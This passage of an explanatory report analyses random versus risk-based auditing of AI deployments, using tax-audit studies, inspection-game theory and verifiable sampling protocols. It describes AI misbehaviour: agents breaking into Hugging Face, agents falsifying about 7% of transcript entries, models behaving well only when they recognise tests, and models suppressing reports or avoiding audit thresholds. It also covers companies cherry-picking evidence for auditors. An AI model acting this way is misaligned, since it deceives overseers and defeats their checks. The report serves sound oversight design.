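| 10% random, model-based estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive, strongest focus on revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive, milder focus | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the highest predictions found the most money, but the resulting estimate of the average underpayment, which came from the model, was off by about 16%. The milder adaptive version found $3.1 million (7%) less and removed nearly all the bias. The uncertainty ranges for the four targeted methods' revenue overlapped, so that difference may be partly due to chance.

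Removing the bias made the estimate much less precise. Combining bias and spread, the milder adaptive version was typically off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the version with 10% random audits and a model-based estimate. For a single year, the biased, model-based estimate would usually have been closer to the truth.

Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, because a public agency often has to guarantee that its estimate isn't systematically wrong. That seems right for a published figure, particularly if it can be averaged over several years, since averaging reduces random error but not bias. An AI overseer that needs only a quick internal estimate could reasonably choose the other method, as long as part of the sample is still chosen at random to check the model.

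The experiment's conditions also favoured purely targeted selection. The simulated population came from a stratified random sample, tax returns change from year to year, and the predictions were noisy, so choosing the returns with the highest predictions still brought in varied cases. The researchers warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population. They also found that favouring returns with uncertain predictions led to more audits of high-income people, because high incomes are harder to predict, but did not recover more money. An AI overseer who sends inspectors wherever the risk model is least certain could similarly end up inspecting more deployments whose behaviour is erratic but harmless.

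### Racial disparity in risk-based audits

A selection rule can also single out one group unfairly without using any information about who belongs to it. The IRS doesn't record race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from names and addresses. The paper examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

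The racial disparity in audit rates came mainly from a difference among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. In the researchers' simulations, selecting claimants by the total amount of underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. This is evidence against the explanation that Black claimants underpaid more, so that any effective rule would have selected them more often. The researchers could test this because the random research audits showed how much tax people in each group actually owed.

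Other goals did produce the disparity. It grew when the simulated rule was set to minimise the number of audits that found nothing, to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, or to limit audits of more complicated returns. A rule can achieve a high success rate by concentrating on small errors that are easy to prove, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good targeting.

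Overseers of AI could easily reward the same thing. If inspectors are judged on the share of inspections that find a violation, they will favour simple deployments with clear rules, such as a small firm's customer-service bot. They may neglect a large company's agents, where violations are harder to prove and could do far more damage. Without a random sample, nobody could tell whether the small firms behaved worse.

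### The cost of a permanent random share

These cases support spending part of every inspection budget on random inspections, even when the risk score works well. If a random inspection finds a serious fault with probability b and a targeted one with probability h, moving a share r of the budget from targeted to random inspections reduces the number of serious faults found by a fraction of about r × (1 − b/h).

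Suppose 5% of the regulator's 2,000 deployments have a serious fault, and 40% of inspections targeted by the score find one. Fifty targeted inspections would find 20 faulty deployments on average, and 40 targeted plus 10 random inspections would find 16.5, a loss of 17.5%. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the 10 deployments dropped from the targeted group would be the lowest-scoring of the 50. In the tax experiment, the formula gives a loss of about 7% for a 10% random share, and the actual loss was about 5%.

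Ten random inspections give only a rough estimate of how many deployments have a serious fault. If all ten are clean, the regulator can rule out only a rate of 26% or more. However, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one example of any given problem that affects a fifth of deployments, including problems the risk score doesn't cover. The regulator can also notice that the score has stopped working if faults keep turning up in deployments ranked as safe.

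Combining results from several years would improve precision, but AI systems may change too fast for that. Fifty clean random inspections over five years would lower the limit to 5.8%. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so those inspections would span about 16 releases. A regulator with remote access to logs could do better by using the random share to review transcripts instead of conducting full inspections, with one or two transcripts from each of several hundred deployments.

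Auditors inside companies often choose none of their audits at random. Gomez and colleagues describe a risk-based approach in which the audit plan follows the organisation's risk profile instead of rotating through its units. This puts scarce specialists where a failure would be worst, but a unit wrongly ranked as safe could go unexamined for years. Reserving one audit in ten for a randomly chosen unit would limit that risk.

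Managers will be tempted to cut random inspections because they always look like the least productive part of the budget. In the tax experiment, more than half of the random audits found almost nothing. The IRS has been reducing its random audits, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to reduce them further. An overseer should therefore set a minimum share for random inspections in writing before the first results come in.

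## When the audited party can influence the sample

A company that knows how an auditor will choose deployments can change how it runs them, and a company that supplies the records can decide which ones the auditor reads. An AI system may also behave differently when it expects review. The sampling formulas assume that neither the company nor the system can influence which items are sampled or alter them in anticipation of review.

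### Evidence that the company selects

OpenAI chose the transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that took part without leaving those signs. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that used the main message board, where the agents coordinated the attack.

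METR then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board's own records and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If all 100 messages had matched a transcript, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of messages without one would have been about 3%.

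The board's records were separate from the transcripts, but OpenAI supplied both. The company had also agreed to only seven questions, none of them about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming, and nothing in its account suggests that the company hid anything. But a less willing company could have stopped after supplying 285 transcripts.

Companies can also influence which results reach the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave assessors access to internal models and confidential information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any participant could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". If ten companies joined such a scheme and the three with serious problems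 withdrew, readers would see results only from the seven without serious problems.

### Why auditors try to be unpredictable

A fixed risk rule gives the audited party a different kind of influence. Suppose a regulator always inspects the 50 deployments with the widest permissions. If the company works this out, it may put its best staff on those deployments and neglect the rest. It need not intend to deceive anyone, since managers tend to spend money on controls where they expect an inspection. The regulator's findings may improve every year while the other 1,950 deployments get worse.

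The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2301* (2010) asks financial auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year. They can vary the timing or locations, arrive unannounced, test accounts they would normally skip as too small or too safe, or pick items outside their usual selection criteria. An overseer of AI could do the same by reading some transcripts from agents with almost no permissions.

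The PCAOB has applied the idea to its own inspections of accounting firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) reports that the board planned to select more audits at random, partly to make inspections less predictable and so encourage quality across each firm's work. According to CFO, board member Jeanette Franzel had earlier given a similar reason for random selection. CFO also noted that there was no evidence that firms could predict the board's choices, so the change was a precaution.

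Risk rules are especially easy to influence when they depend on what the audited party reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a language model reports how much each part of a question influenced its answer. A verifier can check a part by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. Under the natural rule, the verifier checks the parts that the model reported as important. Because the checks are noisy, even an honest report loses some points when checked, whereas a report that nothing was important triggers no checks and loses no points.

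The remedy is to choose some of the checks without regard to the report. Suppose a question has two parts, and changing either one changes the answer half the time. The verifier can check only one part, by changing it three times. Under the paper's scoring rule, an honest report loses 0.083 points on average. Reporting zero for both parts loses 0.33 points if a check happens, so honesty is the better choice only if more than a quarter of the checks are independent of the report. With ten changes per check, the noise is smaller and the threshold falls to 9%.

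A regulator who inspects mainly the deployments that companies themselves label high-risk creates the same incentive. An honest high-risk label brings an inspection, and any inspection carries some risk of an unfair finding. The regulator can weaken the incentive by selecting some deployments for inspection regardless of their labels and by making inspections more accurate.

### A simple inspection game

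Random inspection can also deter violations, even if it reaches few deployments. Suppose a company could save $100,000 a year by switching off a required human approval step in one deployment, and would lose $900,000 if an inspector found out. Let G be the gain if nobody notices, R the loss if someone does, and p the probability of detection. On average, the violation is worth:

(1 − p) × G − p × R

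Complying is worth zero. A company that cares only about the average result therefore has no reason to violate the rule when:

p ≥ G / (G + R)

Here the threshold is 100,000 / 1,000,000, or 10%. The next table shows the penalty a regulator of 2,000 deployments would need at different inspection rates, if every inspection of a violating deployment finds the violation.

| Random inspections a year | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $100,000 gain |
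|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | $900,000 |
| 100 | 5% | $1.9 million |
| 50 | 2.5% | $3.9 million |
| 10 | 0.5% | $19.9 million |

If inspectors recognise only 80% of violations, 50 inspections give a 2% chance of detection, and the penalty has to rise to $4.9 million. A fixed rule does worse because violations in deployments it never selects have no chance of being detected, so no penalty can deter them.

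Widespread violations are much easier to deter. If the company switches off the approval step in 40 deployments, it gains $4 million, but 50 random inspections have a 64% chance of including at least one of the 40. A penalty of about $2.2 million for the whole scheme would then be enough to deter it.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a company that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms. If a compliant company has a probability f of paying the penalty, the condition becomes p ≥ (G + fR) / (G + R). With the original figures, a 2% risk of a wrongful penalty raises the threshold from 10% to 11.8%.

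### Why the inspector should commit in advance

The regulator has incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 and prevents $1 million of public harm if it finds a violation. If every company complied, inspections would look like a waste of money and the regulator would stop them. Companies would then start violating the rule, and the regulator would have to resume inspections.

In theory, both sides end up randomizing. The regulator inspects 10% of deployments, which leaves companies indifferent between complying and violating. Companies violate the rule in 2% of deployments, which leaves the regulator indifferent about inspecting, since 2% of $1 million is $20,000. A larger penalty doesn't reduce violations in this model. If the penalty doubles to $1.8 million, the regulator needs to inspect only 5.3% to keep companies indifferent, but the violation rate stays at 2%.

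The regulator can do better by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) states that, under reasonable assumptions, leadership induces the inspected party to comply. If the regulator committed to inspecting 11% of deployments, a violation would lose the company $10,000 on average. The extra percentage point costs $400,000 a year for 2,000 deployments. Without the commitment, about 40 deployments would break the rule and inspectors would miss 36 of them, at a cost of $36 million.

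The regulator should therefore publish the inspection rate but keep the selection secret until the inspection. It also has to keep inspecting when inspections find nothing, because they would also find nothing if deterrence were working. This is another reason to fix in writing the share of a budget spent on random sampling.

Detection can still come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a critical time, the longest that detection can take and still serve the agreement's purpose. For some AI violations that time is short. If a company removes an approval step in January and an agent deletes data in February, an inspection in December may lead to a penalty for removing the step, but it can't restore the data.

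### Deterring a company and deterring a model

The game describes companies reasonably well, because they have money to lose and usually still exist when the penalty is due. But a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $3.9 million fine, and a manager who saved money by removing a safeguard may have left before the inspection.

The game probably does not describe a model, because a model owns nothing a regulator could take and an agent run usually ends before anyone reviews it. A penalty can affect later behaviour only if somebody includes it in the model's prompt or memory, or uses it in training.

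*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents with rules and sanctions. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Across all agents, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The frequent offender's profile included an instruction to create conflict, so this is weak evidence about models in general, but it suggests that instructions can matter more than penalties. According to the paper, courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents.

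Models can respond to an audit rule if they are told the payoffs. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, commercial language models almost always switched between honest reporting and suppression when the audit rule changed. This result doesn't establish that a deployed model would work out an unstated rule and act on it.

Penalties during training change a model, though not in the way the game predicts. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an automated scorer that could easily be led to give poor answers high scores. With some probability, an audit replaced the score with a more reliable one and added a penalty if the two differed too much. The researchers varied the audit probability but kept the average penalty the same, which should make no difference in the game.

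Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% increased the models' win rate in comparisons of answer quality by about four percentage points. Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. Part of the benefit of auditing may not come from deterrence, because every audit also gave the model a more accurate score to learn from. Random audits worked as well as the same number of targeted ones. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered a check, which the researchers call a first sign that models learn to avoid a predictable rule.

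An overseer should therefore expect random review to deter mainly the company. For a deployed model, the stronger argument for random review is that it gives an unbiased estimate of the model's behaviour. If the overseer draws the sample from all real use after the work is finished, the model cannot know which transcripts reviewers will read.

Tests before deployment lack this protection. Some models can recognise tests, and *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) studies when models can infer that someone is monitoring their reasoning and adapt to it. Suppose a model violates a rule in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of test tasks as tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The violation rate in testing will be 0.2%, no matter how large the sample is.

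### A random draw that outsiders can check

If a company draws the random sample itself, outsiders can't tell whether it drew once or kept drawing until it liked the result. If the auditor draws it, the public has to trust the auditor. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol called NoCherry that removes the need to trust either. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. It works as follows:

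1. The company computes a hash for every item in its collection, mixing in a secret random value so that nobody can guess the contents. It signs the full list of hashes, which commits it to that exact set of items.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers. Each server records the arrival time and rejects the list if it comes too late for the draw. The servers never see the items that the company keeps private.
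3. Everyone waits for a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The list names the current round of the beacon, and the draw uses the number published two rounds later.
4. A fixed formula combines that number with the list to pick the sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Each server issues a signed receipt with the time and the selected items.
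5. The company reveals the selected items and their secret values.
6. The auditor checks the signatures and times, repeats the selection, and confirms that each revealed item matches its hash. A selected item that the company doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

The selection is unbiased if too few of the beacon's operators collude to control it and at least one of the servers the auditor requires is honest. The method takes little computation. For 100,000 items, making the hashes and the list takes about 0.2 seconds once the computer has read the files, and checking a receipt takes between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds. The list takes up about 67 bytes per item, so a list covering a month with a million transcripts would take up about 67 megabytes.

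The protocol makes a sample trustworthy, but the chance of catching a problem is the same as in any other random sample of the same size. If the company has to reveal 10% of its items, the probability that the sample includes at least one bad item is above 0.99 when there are 50 bad items, but only 0.10 when there is only one.

Hidden redraws would remove much of that power. A company could register several lists of the same items, each in a different order, and publish only the draw that looks best. If one draw catches at least one bad item with probability P, then at least one of g draws misses all the bad items with probability 1 − P^g. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% reveal rate, a single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35. With five hidden draws, the probability that at least one misses all ten rises to 0.88.

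Redraws also undermine deterrence. With one bad item, a 10% reveal rate and a single draw, the penalty must be nine times the gain to deter cheating. With five hidden draws, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that it must be 99,999 times the gain.

The protocol therefore requires the auditor and the company to agree in advance on a name for the audit and on the servers. An honest server accepts only one list under each name. After the draw, the auditor asks every server what the company registered, so the company can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. A company could still register under a different identity, so someone outside the protocol has to tie each signing key to an accountable organisation.

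Karamuk and colleagues tested how well three servers on one local network agreed. In all 807 accepted submissions, the servers used the correct round of the beacon. The current version has not yet run in production, and a planned benchmark shared between institutions would be its first deployment.

### What a verifiable draw leaves open

NoCherry proves that the sample was drawn fairly from the committed list, but not that the list was complete. If some agent runs never reached the log, or the company committed only its customer-service transcripts when the auditor wanted all transcripts, every check would still pass. The auditor therefore still has to compare the list with a separate record. Reviewers may also miss a violation in a selected transcript.

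A hash can reveal changes made to a record after the company commits to it, but not whether the record was true at that point. This matters because AI agents can sometimes affect their own records. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though it found only small-scale cases. Committing to transcripts every hour instead of at the end of the month would leave less time for changes, but it wouldn't correct an entry that was false from the start.

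A company may also answer an auditor's test questions with something other than the model's real response. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. In half the cases, the simulated developer returned the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers trained detectors to spot the substitutions and varied how many questions the auditor could ask, how large the detector was, and how much of the classifier's internal workings the auditor could see.

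The detector's score was the chance that it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only the classifier's final answers, the detector scored about 0.5, whether the auditor asked one question or 1,400. Seeing the classifier's raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layers added roughly another 0.11, most of it from the layers nearest the output and the input. Even with full access, the average detector was far from reliable.

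In some other audits, more data is a good substitute for access to the system's internals. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra questions reduced the error by up to 0.10, while access to the internals reduced it by at most 0.03. That makes sense because the difference is a property of the classifier's answers.

Detecting language models' lies fell in between. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the score was 0.98. But on kinds of lies absent from their training, the detectors with the most data and access averaged 0.67, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a detector that works on known lies will catch new ones.

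The classifiers in the manipulation test had only five inputs and were far simpler than a language model, so the exact scores won't carry over to real audits. But real audits that rely on final answers alone will probably fail too, at least when the false answers are plausible, because the auditor has nothing to compare them with. An auditor in that position should ask for a different kind of evidence before asking for a larger sample.

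One such kind of evidence is a record of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cloud provider commits to hashes of a model's intermediate results as it runs. The customer later picks some blocks of the computation, without revealing the choice beforehand, and protected hardware on the provider's side recomputes them. A mismatch shows that the provider used a different model or altered the output. The customer never sees the model's weights, which removes a common reason for refusing access.

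### Assurance levels and who draws the sample

Most audits of AI companies aren't designed to catch deliberate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can justify.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | Deception they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
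| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | None that is intentional |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, internal documents, and staff in several departments | Selective reporting of good test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all infrastructure, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure |

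Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels also determine how much it matters who draws the sample. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements, so the company can largely decide what they see. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence, but they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An auditor who draws the sample at random from a complete list doesn't need to assume it is representative, but if the company picks the logs, the audit's conclusions depend mostly on that assumption.

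Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure at the highest assurance levels. There seems to be little reason to wait until those levels, since an AAL-2 auditor who already receives samples of logs could insist on choosing them at random with almost no extra work. Establishing that the list the auditor samples from is complete is harder. It may require the auditor to account for all of the company's computing power and check that no large system is missing from the records. Until auditors can do that, an AAL-2 report should identify the list its sample came from and who compiled it.

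Companies may also refuse to hand over some selected items. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Their proposal matches NoCherry's treatment of missing items and the rule in ISA 530 for items that an auditor can't test. Without such a rule, a company with one disastrous transcript in the sample would do better to withhold it.
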